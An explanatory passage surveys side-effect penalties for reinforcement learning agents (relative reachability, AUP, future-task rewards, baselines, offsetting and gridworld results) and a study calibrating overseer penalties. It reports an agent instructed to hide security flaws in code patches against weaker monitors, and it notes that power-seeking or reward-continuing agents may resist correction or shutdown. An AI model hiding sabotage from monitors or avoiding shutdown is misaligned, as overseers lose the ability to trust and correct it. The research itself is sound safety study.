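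Suppose that by default the agent could reach states $a$, $b$, $c$ and $v$, where $v$ needs the vase, and that after the swap it can reach $a$, $b$, $c$ and $u$, where $u$ needs the sushi. Empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits in both cases, so it does not fall. If we ignore route length, relative reachability over these five states gives a penalty of 0.2 for losing $v$. A penalty on every change gives 0.4, because it also counts gaining $u$. The future-task average drops from 0.8 to 0.6, since only $a$, $b$ and $c$ are reachable both by default and after the swap.

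Turner and colleagues add that empowerment is too sensitive to how a designer encodes the agent's actions. They also note that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested minimising empowerment rather than preserving it, on the theory that an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects.

### An agent that learns its goal late

The repeated game behind AUP was only an analogy until Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) turned it into a mathematical problem, called a *delayed specification game*, in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. A person knows the true reward function, and an assistant knows only a probability distribution over the possible ones. At a random time $t$, the person reveals the true function, and from then on the assistant follows the best policy for it. The problem is how the assistant should act before then.

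Their Theorem 2.7 splits the expected true reward into two parts. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward of state $s$ over the distribution. The assistant's expected discounted reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar R(s_i)\right]\right] + \mathbb{E}_{t,\,s_t}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\right],$$

where

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right].$$

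POWER is the average optimal value from state $s$, excluding the current step's reward and rescaling the rest. The proof splits each trajectory at time $t$, when the assistant learns the true reward function. Before then, the assistant must follow the same policy whatever that function is, so only the average reward matters. Afterwards, it obtains the optimal value for that function.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

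- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and both players observe the state fully.
- The possible rewards are bounded and depend only on the state.
- The person's actions do nothing except communicate.
- The person reveals the whole reward function at once, truthfully, at a time that doesn't depend on anything the assistant has done.
- The assistant has no other way to learn about the reward function.

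If the person never reveals the true reward function, the assistant's best option is to maximise the average reward. If every state has the same average reward, it should choose actions based only on POWER.

When the person has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing the function at each step, the problem becomes much easier to solve, because by Theorem 2.9 the assistant can treat $(1-p)\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V_R^*(s)]$ as an ordinary reward with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Turner and colleagues describe the future-task reward as approximately a special case, in which each possible true function rewards a single state and all states are equally likely. But with that distribution $\bar R$ is the same everywhere, so the assistant would have no current task, whereas Krakovna and colleagues' agent has a known task reward in addition to the future-task reward. The game also differs in that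 $p$ determines the weight on later ability, while Krakovna and colleagues' designer chooses the corresponding weight, $\beta$.

The theorem supports the basic future-task reward more than the version with a reference agent. In the food example, suppose the true reward function is equally likely to reward either every step spent in $x_0$ or every step spent in $x_1$. The average reward is 0.5 in both states, but POWER is 1 in $x_0$ and 0.5 in $x_1$. The best policy keeps the food away from the person until they say what they want.

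Within the game this isn't a mistake, because the assistant believes the person is as likely to want the food left on the plate as to want it gone. The result would be different if the distribution over goals reflected the person picking up a fork. Interference could therefore result from a poor distribution rather than a missing baseline. But the game can't represent the person's choice to eat as evidence, since their only action in it is to reveal the reward function.

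Subtracting a baseline doesn't help by itself. Proposition 3.3 rewrites the assistant's reward as

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing})\right] - V_R^*(s_i)\right],$$

where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of a baseline policy. This resembles AUP and relative reachability, but the baseline term is the same for every policy. It has no effect on the best one, which still takes the food. In relative reachability the baseline matters because the formula discards gains separately for each goal.

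Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and call choosing a baseline and deciding how to treat gains "more of an art than a science". They also warn that an assistant that seeks its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it. This can't happen in the game, where the timing assumption means that nothing the assistant does can delay the correction.

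The researchers tested whether careful behaviour earns a higher score in the game by comparing an AUP agent with an ordinary one in two gridworlds. One had a box that can get stuck in a corner, and the other had a person walking back and forth. The true reward function was revealed at step 10. Across 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, the AUP agent scored higher on 78 per cent in the box world but only 49 per cent in the world with the person, and the researchers were unsure why.

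When the true function rewarded the goal and penalised the side effect, AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points. When the true function was the exact reverse, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20. An extra experiment removed the absolute value from AUP. As printed, the resulting formula penalised gains and rewarded losses, but the agent behaved the same. This suggests that these two worlds are a poor test of how a penalty should treat gains.

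### Setting the weight during use

None of these methods tells a designer what weight will keep harm below a given level. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP so that the weight adjusts itself. They also replace the values $Q_i$ with arbitrary scores $q_i$ from a group of overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple safety checks. With $a_0$ as a cautious default action, the penalty is

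$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|,$$

and the agent chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. The penalty also no longer depends on what the agent can do later, unless an overseer takes that into account.

After each action, the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

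$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore balances 19 harmless ones, so the changes cancel when 5 per cent of actions are harmful.

Theorem 4.10 bounds the average loss up to step $t$:

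$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

$\bar\lambda$ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default action. Above $\bar\lambda$ the loss is 0, so the weight falls and never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$. Since every loss above the target raises the weight, the total excess loss is also limited. If $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the extra term is about 0.037 after 300 steps.

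The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It requires finitely many states and actions, a default action that never causes loss, a positive penalty for every other action, and a starting weight no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$. The program must also observe each loss exactly and immediately, although Overman and Bayati prove weaker bounds for noisy or delayed observations. The bound does not require good overseers, since even random positive penalties would satisfy the theorem. With random penalties, though, the agent would give up useful actions as readily as harmful ones.

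One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch was the default.

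| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates follow the targets closely, but the overseers added little to the number of problems solved. A designer who knew the 55 per cent figure could ignore the overseers and choose at random between the default patch and the most thorough one. Choosing so that 5 per cent of patches are flawed would solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 14.3 per cent for the method. At every target tested, the method solves between about 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points more than such a mixture, or one to four more problems out of 300.

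The automatic adjustment was more useful when conditions changed. When the share of thorough patches with a hidden flaw jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the method stayed within about 2 points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote went well above it.

The other main test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games for measuring unethical behaviour. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent produced violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without oversight. With the 15 per cent target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. The method used the lowest violation count to define the default, so a language model had to count the violations in every available action beforehand. The test shows that the weight can be adjusted to suit a target when such counts exist.

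The future-task reward is meant for cases in which nobody has listed the possible harms, but the automatic weight needs someone or something to recognise harm after each action. It could replace a designer's search for $\beta$ only where harm can be recognised in this way. The automatic weight also controls average harm, so it is unsuitable for rare disasters. With a target of 5 per cent, a cooking robot could burn down one kitchen in twenty and still meet the target. For such harms, Overman and Bayati see their method as an addition to monitoring individual actions.

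## What doing nothing means, and from when it is counted

The reference agent usually does nothing, which is a terrible policy for some machines. A NeurIPS reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper gave the example of an autonomous car, which makes no progress if it does nothing, and wrote that inaction "could be pessimal" in many settings. Lindner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a car on a highway will probably crash if its driving system stops acting.

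Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline policy represents what happens by default, so it need not be safe or achieve anything useful. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway don't count as the agent's side effects. For example, if a car stays switched off in the garage and two other drivers collide that afternoon, the parked car didn't cause the collision.

Krakovna, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Vika, also defended this position in the comments under her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). She likened doing nothing to a world in which nobody ever deployed the agent. If someone dies in that world, the death is not part of the agent's impact. When a reader asked whether the baseline should treat good and bad defaults differently, she replied that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each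 environment, which these methods are meant to avoid.

This answer is convincing for an agent that starts out as a bystander, but less so for one that is already in control. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. The reference agent does nothing and soon crashes. Suppose the environment has a thousand states and the reference agent can now reach only one of them, the wreck. The real agent gets credit only for future tasks that both agents can do, so from then on their average value is at most 0.001, however well it looks after the car. The remaining reward even favours crashing, because reaching the wreck is the only future task that still counts. The reward for the current task would normally outweigh such a small amount, but the auxiliary reward no longer encourages the agent to keep other tasks possible.

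In the revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem. On a winding road, a car crashes whenever the agent stops steering, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggested following the road as a better default, but found this hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, perhaps one designed by experts, though they admit that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Both proposals require someone to decide how the car should behave, which Krakovna's answer was meant to make unnecessary.

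### Defining inaction

Gridworlds usually have a *noop*, an action that does nothing. The 2018 paper assumes that taking this action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier defined inaction as the agent never being switched on. Lindner and colleagues point out that these definitions differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its environment. For example, a robot standing idle in a doorway blocks the way, while a robot still in its box does not. *Low impact agency* also considers empty text as a way of doing nothing. For a program that answers urgent questions, a blank reply might do more harm than being unavailable, since the user may wait for another reply.

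Many environments have no noop action, and Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world. The 2020 paper leaves the choice of baseline policy outside its scope and assumes the designer supplies one.

### Two ways to compare

Even with a clear noop, the designer has to decide when the imagined inaction begins. The reference state is the state the environment would be in if the agent had followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode (*initial mode*) or for the last step only (*stepwise mode*). After an hour's work, initial mode compares the current state with the one an hour of inaction would have produced, while stepwise mode compares it with the one that would have resulted if the agent had been idle for only the last step.

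The future-task reward uses the initial mode, while AUP and the revised version of relative reachability use the stepwise mode. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the stepwise mode doesn't fit the 2020 paper's mathematics, because it would make the reference state depend on the agent's own policy.

This dependence would also bring back the incentive to interfere. Suppose a dish is moving along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. If the agent puts the dish on a shelf, the stepwise default from the next step on is an uneaten dish, so future tasks that need the dish count again. With the numbers from the earlier food example, the average future value is 0.95 while the food is uneaten and 0.5 once it is eaten, so the agent would take the dish off the belt. Relative reachability avoids this problem because it measures only the loss compared with the reference state. Once the dish is on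 the shelf or eaten, continuing to do nothing causes no further loss.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise mode can miss damage that comes some time after the action that caused it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high building. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the comparison shows no difference when it hits the ground.

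Penalties based on what the agent can still do, such as relative reachability, can penalise the agent as soon as it drops the vase. If nobody can catch the vase, the agent has already lost every future task that needs it. With these penalties, the stepwise mode misses the damage when the agent could still prevent it but doesn't, as when it has put a vase on a conveyor belt and could still take it off.

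The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent now stops acting. The program makes one prediction from the agent's present state and another from the reference state, then compares them. In the revised 2018 paper, the rollout value of a state $s$ for a goal $x$ is

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x(s^{(k)}),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ idle steps from $s$, and $V_x$ is how well the agent can attain the goal from there.

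Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt, and the vase will fall off and break two steps later. For a goal that needs the vase, ignoring travel time, $V_x$ is 1 now and after one idle step, and 0 after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. If the agent had left the vase alone, the value would be 1, so the agent loses 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt, while the vase is still whole.

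Turner and colleagues' version compares the two predictions at a single later step, which is simpler but misses any damage after that step. Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent stops after its next action. For instance, an agent that considers jumping can't include its landing in the prediction. They suggest instead predicting what the agent's current policy would do.

### The open door

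Rollouts have a more basic limitation, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent that has to leave a house and go to a store. The example has six states:

- $x_H$: the agent is in the house, the door is closed and the vase is intact.
- $x_{OV}$: the agent is outside, the door is open and the vase is intact.
- $x_{OB}$: the agent is outside, the door is open and the wind has broken the vase.
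- $x_{CV}$: the agent is outside, the door is closed and the vase is intact.
- $x_{SB}$: the agent is at the store and the vase is broken.
- $x_{SV}$: the agent is at the store and the vase is intact.

The agent has to open the door, which changes the state from $x_H$ to $x_{OV}$. If it then does nothing, the wind knocks over the vase and the state becomes $x_{OB}$. If it closes the door, the state becomes $x_{CV}$. The agent can go on to the store in either case.

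The table shows the penalty for one future task that needs the vase, with $\gamma = 0.9$ in the rollouts and no discounting for travel time. The three numbers in each cell are the penalties for opening the door, for the next step and for arriving at the store.

| Comparison | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
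| Stepwise with rollouts, every change | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0 |
| Initial, losses only | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In stepwise mode, the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 for opening the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. If closing the door delays the agent even slightly, the agent leaves it open at every weight $\beta$. A penalty that counts every change, such as AUP's, makes this worse because it also penalizes saving the vase, which is now a change from the default.

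In initial mode, the reference agent is still in the house with the door closed and the vase intact. The agent gets no penalty for opening the door as long as it can still save the vase. The penalty starts when the vase breaks, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Krakovna's LessWrong post applies the same reasoning to a car. The agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing the road at a red light ahead. In stepwise mode, the agent is penalised for hitting the pedestrian as soon as it accelerates, even if it later stops, because the penalty is based on the rollout. After that, running the red light is the default, so the agent has no reason to brake and would probably incur a penalty for doing so. The initial mode compares the outcome with a car that never set off, which gives the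 agent a reason to stop at the light.

Stuart Armstrong objected in a comment that hitting a pedestrian is bad while startling a pigeon into flight is fine, so the method must include information about what the events mean. Vika replied that the baseline only has to give the agent a reason to undo delayed effects of either kind. A separate part of the penalty measures how much each effect matters, and hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than startling the pigeon.

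Armstrong also took the post as evidence that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning the agent may gain by restricting its own later choices. A follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2020), attributes the inconsistency to the search over the agent's possible policies, which AUP uses to calculate how well the agent could pursue each goal, rather than to restarting the comparison at every step. The future-task reward involves a similar search, so choosing the initial mode may not prevent this problem.

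### Putting the vase back

Closing the door is an example of *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. The initial mode encourages this, but sometimes the designer wanted that effect.

The revised 2018 paper tests this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. In initial mode, the reference agent has done nothing, so its vase is broken. After collecting its reward, the agent can make its own world more like the reference agent's by putting the vase back on the belt.

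The future-task reward creates this incentive too. If the agent can break the vase in one step, the calculation is the same as in the food example, except that the default is a broken vase instead of eaten food. The average future value is 0.45 if the agent keeps the vase and 0.5 if the agent breaks the vase. The agent has already collected its task reward, so it breaks the vase for any positive $\beta$.

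In the 2018 paper's experiments, relative reachability with discounting and the initial mode made the agent put the vase back. Without discounting, an agent penalized only for losses left the vase off the belt, because it could still put the vase back at any time and so had lost no options. An agent penalized for every change put the vase back with or without discounting. In stepwise mode, no version made the agent put the vase back, since an intact vase off the belt became the new default.

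These results led Krakovna and colleagues to recommend the stepwise mode in 2019, but in 2020, after considering the open door, they recommended the initial mode instead. Krakovna explained on AXRP that she no longer thought offsetting was always bad. The agent should undo effects that only helped it reach its goal, such as an open door, and keep effects that were the point of the task, such as a rescued vase. The stepwise mode discourages offsetting in both cases, while the initial mode allows it in both.

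### Rewarding the result

Krakovna and colleagues propose using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for taking the vase off the belt. They consider this a fair demand because the task reward is supposed to specify what the agent should achieve, even if it can't list everything the agent should avoid.

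Suppose this reward is 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an episode that never ends, an agent that has just rescued the vase can expect a return of $10 + 0.45\beta$ if it keeps the vase and $1 + 0.495\beta$ if it breaks the vase on the next step. It therefore keeps the vase for every weight $\beta$ below 200, whereas with the single reward it breaks the vase at any positive weight.

The original reward was badly designed in any case. Filan said in the interview that an agent rewarded for each removal would have an incentive to push the vase off the belt and back on as many times as possible. Krakovna said her first version of the test had produced this behaviour. She fixed it by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called a bit of a hack.

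Filan doubted that designers could specify everything they want to keep. A cure for cancer developed by an AI system is meant to let people live longer and do things with the extra years. If the system invents something like the internet, people go on to do many things with it. An agent might produce something that technically meets the specification but is unusable. Under the initial mode, it could even have a reason to do so, because the reference agent's world has no cure. People who live longer also use things up, and the comparison counts this against the agent because it would not have happened by default.

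Krakovna agreed that specifying all these later benefits is difficult, and that they can be hard to separate from side effects. She discussed Filan's example of an agent that builds a nuclear power plant, which causes pollution. The agent should clean up the pollution but leave the plant running. She thought distinguishing the two might require information about human preferences.

Lindner and colleagues add three objections to rewarding every completed state:

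- A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it pursue the completed state despite other damage.
- Some tasks have no clear point of completion and provide rewards throughout the episode.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The last objection is especially serious for the future-task reward. Because this reward counts only losses, it does little to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

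They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This rule handles the two simple examples correctly, since the open door is a step towards reaching the store, while the intact vase is a consequence of taking it off the belt. But it doesn't seem to solve the power plant example. Pollution is as much a consequence of a working plant as electricity is, so the rule would stop the agent from undoing either.

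### Agents that run for a long time

The initial mode also becomes less meaningful the longer an agent runs. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that, for an agent acting continuously, this mode compares the real world with one in which the agent had done nothing all along, and that the two increasingly differ.

Suppose a household robot has watered the plants for a year. In the reference agent's world, the plants died in the first few weeks. Future tasks that need living plants are impossible there, so the auxiliary reward no longer gives the robot any reason to protect the plants in the real house. The robot could knock them over without penalty, and would even gain slightly by bringing the house closer to the default.

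*Low impact agency* gives another reason to worry about offsetting over long periods. People may have made decisions based on a change the agent made long ago, so reversing it could cause severe harm. It is usually safe to close a door a minute after opening it, but someone may now rely on a bridge the agent built last year to get to work.

The initial mode also violates part of the *Markov property*, the assumption in standard reinforcement learning methods that a reward depends only on the present state and action, because the program has to know how much time has passed since the start. Krakovna's post suggests choosing one state at random from the predicted course of inaction and using it as the reference throughout. Alternatively, the program could calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the predicted results of the agent's policy with those of doing nothing.

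To limit both drift and unwanted offsetting, the post also proposes restarting the comparison whenever the agent receives a task reward. The reference agent would then do nothing from the agent's current state onward. In the conveyor belt example, the comparison would restart with an intact vase off the belt. Keeping the vase would give an average future value of 0.95 and breaking it 0.45, so the agent would not break it. In the door example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store, so until then the comparison is still with the closed door.

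The proposal requires task rewards to be rare. If the designer also gave small rewards for progress, such as getting through the door, the comparison would restart with the door open and the agent would again have no reason to close it. The program still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task, to detect damage that has not happened yet. For example, if the agent receives its reward when the power plant is finished, a rollout could be used to penalise it for future pollution. This would give it a reason to install filters before finishing, but no reason to clean up afterwards, because a polluting plant would be the new default.

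Restarting the comparison could also bring back interference. If an agent takes the dish off the conveyor belt just before collecting a task reward, the uneaten dish becomes part of the new reference state, and the future tasks that need it count again. The paper's definition of an interference incentive doesn't cover this case, because it is stated for an agent without a task reward, for which the comparison never restarts.

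*Low impact agency* describes a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the plan with doing nothing for the same period. This gives it a reason to close the door within that window, but no reason to undo work from long before. But the comparison misses any damage after the window, so the designer has to know how long side effects take to appear. On AXRP, Krakovna called resetting the baseline after a completed task "a bit hacky" and thought there might be no elegant answer.

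## The gridworld experiments

The experiments in the 2020 paper avoid most of these difficulties with the baseline. The agent always has a noop action, which leaves it where it is, each episode is one short task, and in most of the worlds nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Krakovna and colleagues chose simple gridworlds because good and bad behaviour is easier to see and isolate there than in a complex environment. In all of them the agent can also move in four directions, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, such as a coin.

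### The four worlds

*Sushi* tests for interference, which means departing from the baseline policy for some purpose other than the task. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. The fastest route leaves the dish alone, while a longer one pushes it off the belt.

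This differs slightly from the restaurant in the 2018 paper, where both routes took the same number of steps. An agent without any penalty had no reason to prefer either route there, and it avoided the dish most of the time but not always. Because the interfering route is now longer, an agent that is indifferent to the dish reliably leaves it alone, which makes the test easier to pass. But an agent that takes the dish now gives up some task reward, so its interference is stronger evidence of a bad incentive.

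*Vase*, from a 2018 project by Gavin Leech and colleagues, is the standard gridworld example. A vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and a longer path goes around it. The agent can reach the goal without doing anything irreversible, so this world tests whether an auxiliary reward can prevent a side effect in the simplest case.

*Box* is the puzzle by Leike and colleagues, modelled on Sokoban, a video game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move. The agent can push it back, but then ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't return to the starting state. Both paths are irreversible, and the puzzle tests whether the agent chooses the less harmful one.

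*Soko-coin* has more objects that the agent can damage and more that it has to use up. Soko-coin-2 has two boxes and two coins, and Soko-coin-3 has three of each. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin and has to collect them all. The boxes are in the way, and the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the task itself is irreversible, as with the eggs in the omelette.

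### How the agents learned

The agents learned by *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each real step, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next state. For example, if the current estimate is 0.5, the step brought no reward, and the highest estimate in the next state is 0.8, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 0.792. Moving a tenth of the way there changes the estimate to about 0.529.

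At the start of training the agent acts entirely at random. The share of random actions then falls steadily to 0 and stays there for the last 1,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues counted side effects and interference only in those last episodes, so the results don't include the vases the agent broke while it was learning.

*Avoiding Side Effects by Preserving the Ability to Do Future Tasks* compared four conditions: no auxiliary reward, the reversibility reward, and the future-task reward with and without a baseline policy. The agent learned the auxiliary reward as it explored. The program used a sample of 10 possible future tasks instead of averaging over all of them. A single sample gives a noisy estimate, but Q-learning averages over many visits to the same state.

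The program also had to learn what would happen by default. It used the agent's experience of taking the noop action, and assumed that nothing would change in states where the agent had never tried it. This gave similar results to a perfect model of the noop, which the 2018 experiments had used. The assumption is always right in Vase, Box and Soko-coin, where nothing moves by itself, so only Sushi tests this part of the method.

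For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight $\beta$, which sets how much the future tasks count: 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. They kept the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward. This is fairer than their 2018 procedure, in which they chose the weight that did best on a hidden performance score measuring whether the agent had behaved as the designer wanted. A designer can calculate that score only if they already know which side effects to look for. The 2020 rule needs only the task reward, which the designer already has.

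### Estimating the value of any goal

The exact version of the method needs a value for every pair of current state and goal state, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of states. Suppose a board has 20 free squares. With two boxes and two coins, there are 3,420 ways to place the agent and the boxes and four combinations of collected and uncollected coins, which makes 13,680 states. With three boxes and three coins, there are 155,040 states. A table of all pairs would have about 187 million entries in the first case (0.75 gigabytes at four bytes per entry) and 24 billion in the second (96 gigabytes).

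These figures are for an invented board and include arrangements the agent could never reach, but they show why adding one box and one coin makes such a difference. In the experiments, the exact method ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3. A computer with more memory might handle that board, but it would also run out if the board had a few more boxes.

The alternative was a *universal value function approximator* (UVFA), a design that Tom Schaul and colleagues published in 2015. It replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any state, including pairs it has never seen together. One part of the network turns the present state into a short list of numbers $\phi(s)$, and the other turns the goal into a list $\psi(g)$ of the same length. The estimate is

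$$V(s,g) = \sigma\big(\phi(s)\cdot\psi(g)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The function $\sigma$ then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives 0.88, meaning that the goal is close, and a sum of $-3$ gives 0.05, meaning that it is distant or unreachable. The estimate is never exactly 0, so even a goal that the agent has made impossible gets a small positive value.

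The network was tiny, and each part had one hidden layer of 30 units and output five numbers. Krakovna and colleagues had also tried up to three layers, 200 hidden units per layer and 50 output numbers, so a moderately larger network apparently gave no better results.

The network learns from the same steps as the agent. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ and arrives in state $y$, the value of each goal before the step should equal $\gamma$ times the best value after it:

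$$V_g(x,a) = \gamma\,\max_b V_g(y,b).$$

After each step, the program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides for 10 randomly chosen goals. (The printed loss adds up the plain differences, but presumably they should be squared, because positive and negative errors would cancel in a plain sum.) The program draws the goals from a store of 100 states that the agent has encountered. When the agent encounters a state that isn't in the store, that state replaces a random stored one with probability 0.01, so a stored state lasts for about 10,000 such encounters on average.

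The exact and approximate agents also differed in other respects.

| | Exact agents | Approximate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Episodes in Soko-coin | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Episodes in the other worlds | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Task reward required when choosing $\beta$ | All of it | At least 90% |
| Random seeds | 10 | 50 |

Any gap between the exact and approximate agents' results may come from these differences as well as from the network. In principle, the discount factor matters most. A goal 20 steps away is worth 0.82 to an exact agent but 0.36 to an approximate one, and each extra step on a detour reduces later reward by 5 per cent for the approximate agent, compared with 1 per cent for the exact agent.

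### Results

The Sushi row gives the average number of interferences per episode, and the other rows give the average number of side effects. "Exact" and "UVFA" refer to how the program calculated the future-task reward.

| World | No auxiliary reward | Reversibility reward | Exact, without baseline | Exact, with baseline | UVFA, without baseline | UVFA, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
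| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

Without an auxiliary reward, the agent takes the shortest route everywhere. This leaves the sushi alone, breaks the vase and traps every box.

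The reversibility reward protects the vase because an agent that walks around it can still return to the start. In Box, the agent loses this reward whichever way it pushes, so it takes the quicker path and leaves the box in the corner. In Soko-coin, it loses the reward when it collects its first coin. After that, nothing discourages it from pushing boxes against walls, and it traps as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues had already found the failure in Box in their 2018 experiments, with all three baselines they tried.

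Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any goal that requires the box to be somewhere else, whereas a box pushed to the right can still be moved to many of those places. The future-task reward therefore leads the agent to take the longer path. In Soko-coin-2, the agent goes around the boxes for the same reason, although doing so uses up both coins.

That result is the most informative about the weight $\beta$, because collecting coins reduces the future value. Ignoring distances, an agent that has taken one coin can reach only half of all states, those in which that coin is gone, and taking the second coin leaves only a quarter. The agent gains 2 from the coins and loses about $0.75\beta$, so it would stop collecting them above a weight of about 2.7. Most of the eight weights in the search are higher than this, yet the search found one at which the exact agent collected both coins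 and trapped no boxes. Krakovna and colleagues didn't report the weights they selected, so it isn't clear how close the agent came to doing nothing.

In Sushi, the exact agent without a baseline takes the dish in every episode. The detour adds only a few steps and the agent still reaches its goal, so the rule for choosing $\beta$ allows this behaviour. With a baseline policy, the agent gains nothing by saving the dish, so it goes straight to the goal.

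Krakovna and colleagues checked the exact agents against value iteration, which computes the best policy directly from a complete model of the environment. They found that every agent had learned the best policy for its auxiliary reward, so the whole numbers in the table result from the rewards and not from chance in training.

On AXRP, Filan asked Krakovna why she ran experiments, since one could have predicted such results by reasoning. She said she needed specific examples to check that a measure behaved as she intended. Filan added that running code is less error-prone than reasoning. While preparing for the interview, he had found that he was wrong about what relative reachability would do in one of his examples.

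### How the approximate agents fail

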